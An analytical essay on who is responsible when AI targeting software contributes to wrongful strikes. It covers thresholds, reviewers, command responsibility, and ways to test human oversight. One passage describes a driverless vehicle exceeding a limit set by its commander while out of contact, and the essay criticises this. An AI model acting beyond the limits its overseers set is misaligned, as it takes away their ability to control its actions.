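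The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI generally, including decision-support software that advises commanders. It says that states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, and should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use lawful. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not say how long a reviewer should spend on each name.

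## Who is responsible when many people and machines shape a targeting decision?

The duty to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests a few officers. When software proposes the targets, people who never learn the target's name can also contribute to a mistake by building the program, setting its threshold or deciding how long a review may take. Some critics fear that with so many people involved, no one will be held responsible. A hypothetical strike shows what each person could have done differently and how few of their failures a court might be able to punish.

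### How Tomas became a target

An army uses a program that scores every adult in an enemy-held city from 1 to 100. It lists the 1,000 people who score 70 or above, 100 of whom are not fighters. After a month the army runs short of targets, so the colonel who manages the program lowers the threshold to 60, which adds 500 names. Engineers at the company that built the program check a sample and correctly report that 23 per cent of the longer list is wrong, which is about 350 of the 1,500 names. But 250 of those mistakes are among the 500 new names, so a newly added person is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. The colonel could work this out from an appendix to the report.

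Tomas is an electrician who mends generators for anyone who pays, including fighters. He scores 64. An analyst has two minutes for his file, sees dozens of calls to known fighters, and confirms him as one of them. A major reads her one-paragraph summary and approves Tomas as a target. A general, who has ordered 100 strikes a day and accepts up to five civilian deaths for each junior fighter, authorises the strike. The bomb kills Tomas, his wife and their two children.

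The pilot hit exactly the house he was aiming at. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, warns against confusing this kind of precision with correct identification, which has to come first. The other people involved all have an excuse:

| | What they did | Their excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Confirmed Tomas as a fighter | She had two minutes, and nobody told her about the new threshold |
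| Major | Approved him as a target | Nothing in the summary looked suspicious |
| General | Set the daily number and the casualty limit, and authorised the strike | Two trained people had approved the target |
| Colonel | Lowered the threshold | He never saw Tomas's name and expected the analysts to catch mistakes |
| Supplier | Built and tested the program | Its engineers reported the error rate, and the army chose how to use it |

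All five excuses are true. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this "problem of many hands" among the barriers to accountability in computing.

How much someone is to blame usually depends on what they knew or could easily have found out, and on what they had the power to change. By that test, the colonel seems more to blame than the analyst. He had the error figures and could have restored the threshold in a minute, whereas she could only have saved people one file at a time. Yet when officials say that a human always decides, they mean the analyst, the major and the general, not the colonel.

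### Two kinds of alibi

Downey argues that officials use the human in the loop to deny that killing has become automated. He also thinks the software itself provides an excuse, because turning people into data makes a death look like the result of a calculation, which can "exonerate anyone involved" in the attack. In Tomas's case, the army could use both excuses by telling journalists that a trained analyst had confirmed him as a target and telling the analyst that the system had done so.

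The two parts of Downey's argument are hard to reconcile. He describes the operator as an "ancillary agent" whose contribution the software almost eliminates, but if people had chosen nothing, they wouldn't need an alibi. His discussion of thresholds may reconcile them. Where people did intervene in Gaza, he writes, they seem to have widened the definition of a threat rather than questioned it. On that reading, people had plenty of influence, but they exercised much of it before the approval that officials tend to emphasize.

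The anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend treats those earlier choices as central. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, written soon after the report on Lavender, she criticises commentators who imagined weapons killing at whim, beyond their operators' control. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told her that the technology was a problem, but that how armies used it depended on "human decisions". The technology writer Brian Merchant said that AI gives an army a rationale for pursuing its existing agenda with more violence and less care.

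Goodfriend accepts the Israeli military's statement that its systems do not act alone, and concludes that this strengthens the case against its officers. She treats the 20-second review as more typical than later reporting supports, but her conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even a unit that reviewed every name for five hours worked under a threshold and a casualty limit that somebody had chosen.

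### How large should the loop be?

The anthropologist Nick Seaver studied the makers of music recommendation software and found engineers listening to playlists and adjusting the settings until the results sounded right. He concluded that supposedly automatic systems are full of people making small choices. In an essay for the Society for Cultural Anthropology, Goodfriend quotes his advice to "look for a bigger loop" when you cannot see a human in the loop.

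This is useful advice for an investigator, who would find only the analyst by looking at just the two minutes spent on Tomas's file. Looking at the whole month would also reveal the roles of the colonel and the general, and reading the contract would reveal the company's.

Goodfriend defines the loop very broadly, including Microsoft engineers who improve speech-to-text software, Amazon workers who maintain data storage, and members of the public whose family photos help train facial recognition. She writes that riding a shuttle bus to a technology campus and typing on a laptop implicates many people in distant war crimes, but adds that politicians and generals still play a pivotal role.

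But "implicated" is too broad a word here. Someone who uploads wedding photos cannot foresee or prevent an airstrike. Coyne made much the same objection to Amoore. A worker who maintains the storage may know who the customer is and can protest or resign, as some have. An engineer who has read that half of the new names are wrong, and keeps improving the program for the same use, knows far more. An investigator who follows Seaver's advice will find the people who contributed, but then has to ask what each of them knew and could change.

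A supplier can also lose the excuse of ignorance. Cheyne Anderson, a Google engineer who opposed the company's work with Israel, told Goodfriend that the photo software Israeli troops were using to identify people in Gaza was trained on family photographs and not designed for life-or-death use on a battlefield. Managers who have heard this from their own staff can hardly claim later that nobody could have known.

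### Who exercises the judgment?

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that relying more on AI makes people more important in war. They reason from economics that as machine learning makes prediction cheaper, the things it must be combined with, chiefly good data and clear judgment, become more valuable. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, while judgment determines what to do about it, given somebody's goals and values.

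The prediction for Tomas is a 50 per cent chance that he is a fighter. Deciding whether that is enough to put him on a list of people to bomb takes judgment, and the colonel made that decision for 500 people at once. Suppose that wrongly flagging a civilian is *c* times as bad as missing a fighter. If *p* is the probability that a person is a fighter, the expected harm of flagging them is (1 − *p*) × *c*, and the expected harm of leaving them off is *p*. Flagging is the better choice only if *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + 1). With *p* at 0.5, that means *c* must be less than 1. So unless the colonel could count on the reviewers to remove the civilians, he treated the death of a civilian as less serious than the escape of a junior fighter. He may never have thought of it that way, and might have been horrified to see the calculation.

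An analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, also describes people as increasingly important, but forecasts that the line between prediction and judgment will blur. It blurred for Tomas's analyst, who thought she was checking a fact about him and didn't know that the word "flagged" also reflected the colonel's opinion about how much risk to civilians was acceptable.

Downey presents Goldfarb and Lindsay as opponents, but both sides could be right, because human judgment can become more important even as an army gives its analysts less and less time for it. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) called human judgment a strategic liability as well as an organisational strength. Their argument that human judgment is becoming more important does little to defend the analyst's two-minute review, but it is a good reason to scrutinise whoever set the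 threshold.

### The moral crumple zone

After a disaster, though, people tend to blame whoever was nearest first. Elish calls a human operator a *moral crumple zone* when they take the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs blame in a way that protects the technology's reputation.

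One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on "human error" on its front page. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, and managers had let a troublesome filter go unrepaired for weeks. Elish points out that "human error" in such reports generally means the operator's error, although designers and managers are human too.

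In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish draws particular attention to the certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it hands over control and gives the pilot a specified time to respond. If the handover goes badly, under those rules the machine is not at fault, so only the pilot can have failed.

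A targeting procedure can also shift blame onto an analyst. The Israeli military's rules forbid analysts to rely on Lavender alone. If a unit did so anyway and killed the wrong man, the analyst would appear to be at fault for breaking the rules, even if her superiors had given her no time to do anything else.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors declined to charge the company.

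Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system. She is writing about how the public assigns blame, mainly in America, not about what courts decide. Her argument also doesn't mean that operators are innocent. The safety driver should have watched the road, and Tomas's analyst could have refused to sign.

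Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, scholars of the ethics of war whom Downey cites, offer a reason why she might not have refused. They argue that systematic killing wears down the moral agency of those who carry it out, as well as devaluing those they kill. When victims appear as an endless series of data points, the people killing them have less and less occasion to ask whether they should. Schwarz and Renic write mainly about autonomous weapons, but someone who approves names all day seems at least as exposed to this loss of moral agency.

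The Israeli testimony partly supports them. B., who had 20 seconds for each name, felt he was little more than a rubber stamp. But the officer who had added targets to the tracking systems on his own initiative later had second thoughts, so he had not lost his conscience. And if B. was right to distrust his grieving colleagues, working without software can damage moral agency too.

If Schwarz and Renic are right, the analyst may deserve somewhat less blame for her thousandth approval than for her first. Her superiors deserve more, because they designed a job that was likely to have this effect on her and could have changed it.

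### Does shared authorship excuse the commander?

Amoore's view of authorship seems to offer the general a better excuse than the one in the table. She holds that no identifiable person is the author of what a machine-learning system produces. The general's lawyer could argue that if nobody was the author of the decision to kill Tomas, nobody can be guilty of it. Jeffery (2021) comes close to this argument in reading Amoore's book as saying that when a surgeon and a robot operate together, neither can be accountable alone.

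The lawyer's conclusion doesn't follow, because guilt isn't a fixed sum that people divide between them. If one man plans a bank robbery, another drives the car and a third threatens the cashier, all three are guilty, though none is the sole author. Finding the planner doesn't clear the gunman of anything. In the same way, discovering the colonel's role gives an inquiry one more person to question, but the general, who ordered 100 strikes a day and authorised this one, is still responsible. The people who set thresholds, quotas and casualty limits are responsible along with whoever authorised the strike.

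Amoore's texts support the first half of this reply well. In a conversation published by the UNSW Centre for Ideas, she said that her approach should "extend the points where we can think about human responsibility" and not reduce it. In her manuscript on doubt, she writes of "all those whose science bears a responsibility" for decisions that include drone strikes, so she plainly thinks scientists are responsible for something. In her reply to Emily Gilbert in the *AAG Book Review* forum introduced by Dwyer and O'Grady, she called the question of who the accountable actors are fundamental.

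They give much less support to the second half. Amoore never says that a commander is excused, but she doesn't explain why he isn't. In the forum she speaks of multiplying "sites of ethicopolitical significance", but a court can't try a site. She offers no way of ranking the contributions, so the colonel and the person who labelled the training images might be treated alike. She also writes in the manuscript that nobody can stand outside this science and judge it good or evil. Even if a court doesn't need to judge the science, it needs enough distance from it to judge the general.

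The reply is a reasonable development of Amoore's position, but it also needs the ordinary test of what each person knew and could change, which she doesn't supply. Amoore objects to the legal habit of looking for one culprit, which she describes in the case of drone pilots. Her objection fits well with Elish's findings, and both give a reason to keep looking for others who may also be responsible after someone has identified the analyst.

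### What a prosecutor has to prove

Moral blame comes in degrees and can fall on people who meant no harm, but criminal law is much narrower. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. If the analyst honestly believed Tomas was a fighter, she lacked that intent, even if she was hasty. The same is true of the major. Their own country's military law might still punish them for neglecting their duty.

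The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled Sarajevo and fired on its people. It held that someone who attacks civilians recklessly can be guilty, but that negligence is not enough. ICC judges, by contrast, have generally read their own statute as requiring more than recklessness.

A prosecutor can also use *command responsibility*, under which a superior may be guilty of crimes that he neither ordered nor took part in. The details vary between courts, but broadly the prosecutor has to prove four things:

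1. Subordinates committed a crime.
2. The superior had effective control over them.
3. He knew about the crime, or had reason to know, before or after it happened.
4. He failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it or have the offenders punished.

The third element of command responsibility, the superior's knowledge of the crimes, has caused the most argument. The United States hanged the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1946 for failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines, and lawyers still dispute whether the prosecution proved that he knew. Additional Protocol I requires that a superior either knew of the crimes or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that they were happening. The Rome Statute is stricter with military commanders, who can be guilty if they "should have known". For civilian superiors, such as ministers,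 the prosecutor must show that they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

These differences affect how much an organisation gains by keeping its leaders ignorant. A commander who never asks how his staff produce targets is less likely to be punished under a rule that requires actual knowledge than under one that also covers what he should have known. Amoore tells how Feynman asked why the engineers' doubts about the shuttle had not reached NASA's calculations. The answer was "better if they don't hear the truth", because then they could not be accused of lying to Congress. Former officials in Israel said reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm.

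A case can also fail on the fourth element. In 2018 ICC appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country.

In Tomas's case, the first element is the biggest problem. If the analyst and the major made honest mistakes, they committed no war crime, and the general can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. The analyst knew Tomas's file and the colonel knew the error rate, but nobody knew both.

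A prosecutor might do better to charge the colonel with his own act. He didn't know that Tomas was a civilian, but if he read the appendix, he knew that half of the new names belonged to civilians. The chance that ten of those names picked at random all belong to fighters is about 1 in 1,000, and for all 500 it is practically zero. Under the Rome Statute, people also intend a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that anyone who sends such a list for attack intends attacks on civilians, even without knowing which names belong to civilians.

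The colonel would answer that he relied on the reviewers to take the civilians off the list. This defence would be fairly strong if he had evidence that they caught most mistakes, but weak if he knew that they had two minutes for each name and hardly ever rejected anybody. No international court seems to have decided such a case, but on this argument the human in the loop could help to acquit the colonel only if the review was real. If the court convicted him, the general could be liable as his superior, provided that the prosecutor proved the other elements.

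The general also accepted up to five civilian deaths for each junior fighter. A disproportionate attack can be a war crime, but the ICC prosecutor must show that the accused knew the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A fixed limit suggests that nobody weighed the lives of Tomas's wife and children against the value of killing one suspected junior fighter, but the limit alone doesn't prove what the general knew.

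Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Goodfriend that technology companies risk being found guilty of aiding and abetting serious crimes. Civilians who help to commit war crimes can be guilty of them, so the Disruption Network Institute's *Architecture of Disappearance* understates the law when it compares suppliers of military data infrastructure to "invisible generals" who have power without a combatant's legal or moral obligations. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch, whose firm had sold poison gas to Auschwitz, and his deputy to death because they knew what the SS was using the gas for. The court acquitted their technician, who had no influence over the sales.

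Tomas's case is much less clear. The program also finds real fighters, and the engineers disclosed its errors. The ICC can try individuals but not companies, and its statute requires a helper to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. An executive who learned of the deaths and had the program retuned to produce more such names would be more exposed to prosecution than the engineers who wrote the appendix, but would still be hard to convict.

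All these cases depend on records of who changed the threshold, when, and what they had read. In *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare*, Ling (2024) asks whether relying on AI in huge military networks will make war crimes impossible to investigate. She worked on such networks as a technical sergeant in the US Air Force's drone surveillance programme. Her worry is serious, but software could just as well make investigation easier. A shouted order leaves no trace, while a program can log every change to a threshold if the army chooses to have it do so.

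Armies often fail to hold anyone to account even without much AI. Suchman describes the journalist Azmat Khan's analysis of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and 2018. Khan found repeated failures to detect civilians, investigate on the ground and hold people accountable in ways that would prevent repeats. Outside prosecutors face obstacles too. When the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister in November 2024, its judges said the material before them established only two incidents of attacks intentionally directed against civilians. Israel rejects the court's jurisdiction.

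Even if no individual is guilty of a crime, the state can be responsible. If its forces broke the law of armed conflict by failing to do everything feasible to verify that Tomas was a lawful target, the state owes compensation, and nobody has to prove what the analyst or the colonel intended. In practice, his surviving relatives would probably have to ask the army that killed him for compensation. Barakat, the survivor of the American attack near Barisha, tried this without success.

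## What would make human review more than a formality?

A reviewer might prevent a wrongful strike, whereas prosecution and compensation come afterwards. Officials often treat the reviewer's presence as proof that review works. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this reassurance to greenwashing, in which companies advertise their environmental virtues and leave out their pollution. The paper deals mostly with civilian systems, where even a nominal reviewer can be legally useful. Some rights under the European Union's data protection law, for example, apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

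One proposal is to ask what effect the human in the loop has and what evidence shows it, and to survey people who work with such systems about how often they override the machine. An army could also calculate the percentage of targets its analysts reject, but that figure is easy to misread.

### What a 1 per cent rejection rate shows

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 names and reject 10 of them.

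| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians among the 1,000 names | 12 | 200 |
| Names rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Civilians among the names rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Civilians approved as targets | 2 | 198 |

A minister who says that trained analysts reject 1 per cent of the computer's suggestions could be truthfully describing either of two very different offices. Office A has an excellent program and careful analysts. Office B has a poor program, and its analysts reject a name now and then, more or less at random. The rejection rate depends on how often the program is wrong, how many of its mistakes the analysts catch and how many genuine fighters they reject, and one percentage isn't enough to work out all three.

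Seeded errors would show the difference between the offices. Each office would mix in 50 files on people it knows to be civilians, written to look like the rest. If Office A's analysts work as well as before, they will catch about 42 of the 50, while Office B's will probably catch one or none. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The offices should also add 50 files on known fighters, because an analyst could catch every civilian by rejecting everybody.

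The 1 per cent rejection rate can now be used to estimate the program's mistakes in Office A. If the analysts there catch 84 per cent of mistakes and reject no fighters, 10 rejections mean that the program made about 12 mistakes and the analysts missed about two. In Office B the analysts reject civilians and fighters at the same rate, so nothing can be learned about the program from their rejections. A second team could still investigate 100 randomly chosen approved names from each office, taking as much time as it needed. It would expect to find about 20 civilians in Office B and probably none in Office A.

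The 100 test files add 10 per cent to the analysts' work. Somebody must also remove them before anyone plans a strike, since a file left in by mistake could lead to the killing of someone the army knew was a civilian. Invented people at invented addresses would be safer, as long as the analysts couldn't tell they were invented. The test also covers only the kinds of mistake its designers thought of. An office could be good at catching phones that had changed owners and still miss an outdated label on a school.

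### Evidence that does not come from the score

Analysts who miss the planted errors may be careless, or they may lack the evidence to catch them. Baum and Laux use breast screening to illustrate a better arrangement. Software flags likely abnormalities, and the radiologist examines the image herself and considers the patient's history. In targeting, the analyst would similarly consider at least one piece of evidence that the program did not use, such as an intercepted conversation in which the proposed target talks about his part in the fighting. Inspectors can check a sample of approved files for such evidence.

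Elliott thinks the Gospel and Lavender could have been useful starting points, like a specialised search engine, if the IDF had employed enough analysts to investigate each location and each of the 37,000 names further. That would have required more staff or a slower campaign.

Two reports can also look independent when they come from the same place. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recounts a case CNN revealed in September. During the war with Iran, American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. If another analyst had found that report in a file, it would have looked like corroboration from a colleague. Each item therefore needs a note of its original source and any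 software that helped write it.

Keating also reports that after the Minab strike Palantir changed Maven so that it reviews its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch an outdated label if the program consults new images, but a second check of the same database will repeat the mistake.

### Enough time, and for which targets

The US Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims to make it possible to hit 1,000 targets an hour. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* works this out at under four seconds per decision, which assumes that decisions are made one at a time. With 334 reviewers working at once, each target could get 20 minutes of review at the same overall rate. Review time therefore depends partly on the number of reviewers, and an inspector can check it by dividing the total hours they worked by the number of files they handled.

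Some targeting decisions have to be made in less than 20 minutes. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes an AI highlighting a single building on a targeting screen when the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. A proper review would mean sending the aircraft home, and if the building holds a rocket crew, people elsewhere may die. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that procedures designed for fighting insurgents would work in a much bigger and faster war against a country like China.

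He is probably right that an army could not apply the same procedure to every target in such a war. But many targets in a large war are buildings that will still be there tomorrow. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a military cannot use time pressure it created to excuse skipping precautions. An army could reserve short reviews for targets that are about to move or fire, and make officers record why each one was urgent, though officers might then call everything urgent. A compulsory minimum review time wouldn't solve this either, because an officer could leave the file open without examining it.

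### Freedom to refuse

The defence bill the US Senate drafted in 2026 would require the military to train people to question and override an AI system's output, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Such training is of little use to an analyst who expects to lose a promotion for overriding the system. Inspectors could check whether analysts have a daily quota and what happened to those who rejected the most names.

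They should also check whether rejected names were resubmitted. Suppose each analyst has a 30 per cent chance of approving a particular civilian by mistake. If a superior can pass the file to up to three analysts until one approves it, the chance of approval is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66 per cent. An army could rule that a rejected name may be resubmitted only with new evidence, but it would then miss some fighters whom the first analyst wrongly rejected.

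### Knowing how often the program is wrong

Reviewers who do not know the program's error rate cannot judge how closely to check its output. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls the aim calibration, which means that people's expectations of a technology match its actual performance. Reviewers can also distrust a system too much if it has improved since it earned a bad reputation.

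A single overall rate is not enough, because accuracy changes with conditions. Maven at first had far more difficulty with tanks in snow, so an analyst working in winter needed the figure for snow. The rate also changes whenever somebody moves the threshold or updates the model, so staff would have to check a fresh sample each time, which could take hours or days. Colonel Yoav's unit in Israel, which updated its systems 15 times a day, could not have done this without slowing down considerably.

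Telling analysts that the program is nearly always right may also make them check less, as the experiments on rare errors suggest. Vaccaro and co-workers' survey of over a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that people and AI deciding together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the people and increased it elsewhere.

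An analyst who can only approve or reject names cannot add a civilian to the list. If she rejects names that an accurate program got right, the army loses some genuine targets, which is a different kind of loss from bombing the wrong house. This difference weakens the case for removing the human from any highly accurate system, which the argument above would support if taken at face value.

### Records of approvals that proved wrong

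The Senate's bill would create a repository of failures in military AI, and a separate proposal by Senator Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Just Security notes that most of the proposals focus on technical faults and few require reports on harm to civilians or on people relying too much on the software. To reconstruct the decision about Tomas, the electrician whom an analyst approved after two minutes, an investigator would need that day's threshold and program version, and what the analyst had on her screen. Software can save all of this without slowing anyone down.

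Finding out who died is much slower, and may be impossible where the army does not control the ground. A record with no wrongful approvals may therefore mean that nobody investigated. Officers can also manipulate the rejection rate once they know outsiders are watching it, for example by ordering analysts to reject one name in 20. Seeded files and random reinvestigation are harder to fake.

### Tracking and tracing

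A reviewer can have all this and still work inside a badly designed process. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers two tests for the whole process, including the people in it.

They call one of them *tracking*, which means that the system must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They borrow the logic from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. In an attack, the method would have to report children if they were at the target and report none if they were not, and the attack would have to change according to the result. They describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but by relying on snow in the background, so it would have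 mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

The program that flagged Tomas fails in the same way. It flagged him because of his calls to fighters, and would have done so whether he was fighting or mending generators. A good reviewer could have taken that difference into account, and planting deliberate errors is a practical way to find out whether any reviewer does. Under the test, designers and lawmakers can also supply the relevant reasons, so a person does not always have to approve each target.

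*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognise, or be in a position to recognise, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that opens when programmers know a machine's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine. Tomas's colonel knew the error rate and expected the analysts to deal with it. The general who authorised the strike relied on two approvals that he had no reason to think worthless.

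The phrase "in a position to" makes the tracing condition too easy to meet. The colonel could have understood his responsibility if he had thought about it for a minute, so an army might claim he meets the condition. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reads the condition more strictly. Arbitrarily naming someone as responsible is not enough, since that person also needs the right training and a workable way to act.

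Kozlovski's main objection, which concerns tracking, is that the reasons for and against an action sometimes do not favour a single answer, even when someone has identified them all. Two careful officers may disagree about whether a fighter is important enough to justify the risk to his neighbours. Seeded files can show whether reviewers get the facts right, but no test file has a correct answer to that question. An attack can also pass both tests and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it.

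### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think the idea of control suits armies badly. They take four requirements from earlier definitions. Operators need training and clear information, and a way to intervene with enough time to use it. Tests must show that the system is predictable and reliable, and a framework must keep people accountable for it from design to retirement. They object that close supervision gives up the speed that made the machine worth having, and fails when an enemy disrupts communications.

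One proposal is to extend "mission command", which many Western armies say they practise, to machines. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In a fictional example, a wounded soldier needs surgery and enemy missiles rule out an evacuation by air, so the commander sends him in a driverless vehicle. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report if a change would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves when the news arrives partway through.

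Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the detour served the commander's purpose. It probably was a success for the soldier. But the vehicle exceeded a limit while it was out of contact with the person who had set that limit, and approving an airstrike after the bomb has fallen serves no purpose. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust between soldiers does not carry over to machines, and that building reliable limits into a machine is an unsolved problem.

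The two ideas are closer than their names suggest. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight by an operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in control from far away and well in advance. A commander who understood a thoroughly tested machine and set firm limits on it could satisfy both definitions. In an office that reviews names, such a limit might forbid anyone to lower the threshold without first running a new error test. The software would have to stop at that limit rather than reinterpret the order.

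### Agreeing which judgments stay human

Summers, writing in October 2026, wants Western governments to redesign oversight rather than give it up, and to agree which judgments should remain human before they fully integrate these systems. He argues that a guided missile carries out a decision a person has already made, while AI makes the decision itself, faster than anyone can question it. He wants the same technology to strengthen oversight as well as speed up targeting.

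One of his examples is a compound in a crowded district where intelligence has located a commander responsible for scores of deaths among allied troops. The strike would be lawful, but no fixed rule settles whether it is worth the political damage. That judgment is a good candidate to leave to humans, as is the choice of thresholds and casualty limits. An agreement would also have to define what "human" requires, since an official who decides in 14 seconds from a machine's summary has technically kept the judgment.

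Others would prohibit some uses. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", until states can ensure, among other things, that the work moves no faster than users can mentally handle. The bans in the Senate's bill are much narrower, covering nuclear launches, some surveillance inside the United States, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The bill would still allow target-finding software that advises people.

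The moratorium's effect depends heavily on how "basis" is read. The IDF already says that its tools can never be the sole basis for a target, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. Under a strict reading, an army that complied might act more slowly than an enemy that did not. It might also lose software that detects a playground at a supposed military site. States could reduce that loss by banning programs that propose targets while allowing programs that only flag evidence against a target.

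### When people make the mistakes

Supporters of the software can reply that armies also kill the wrong people without it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls this happening in August 2009, when his platoon of US Army Rangers was fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan, but he still argues for human judgment. Just Security compares an American strike on a civilian car in 2021 with an Israeli one in southern Lebanon in November 2023, which killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters. The mistakes were much alike, although the Israeli strike came amid reports that the army was using AI to find targets. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers", and that AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where their data came from.

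This reply defeats any proposal that assumes people are safer. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin offers a fair standard. It would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, their error rate is no higher than that of human operators doing similar work. An army could apply the same standard to targeting software by giving the software and human analysts the same files, then establishing the truth about each file.

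Software that lowers the error rate can still increase the number of wrongful strikes, because faster targeting can mean more strikes overall. The United States reportedly selected ten times as many targets on the first day in Iran as it could have processed before Maven. Suppose people working without software select 100 targets and get 4 per cent wrong, while people using it select 1,000 and get 2 per cent wrong. With the software, the army makes 20 wrongful strikes. If it would have hit all 1,000 targets anyway, only more slowly, it would have made 40 without the software, so the software prevents 20. If it would have stopped at 100 targets, it would have made four, so the software adds 16. If Israeli officials are right that their recent campaigns could not have reached the same scale without such systems, many of those strikes would not otherwise have happened.
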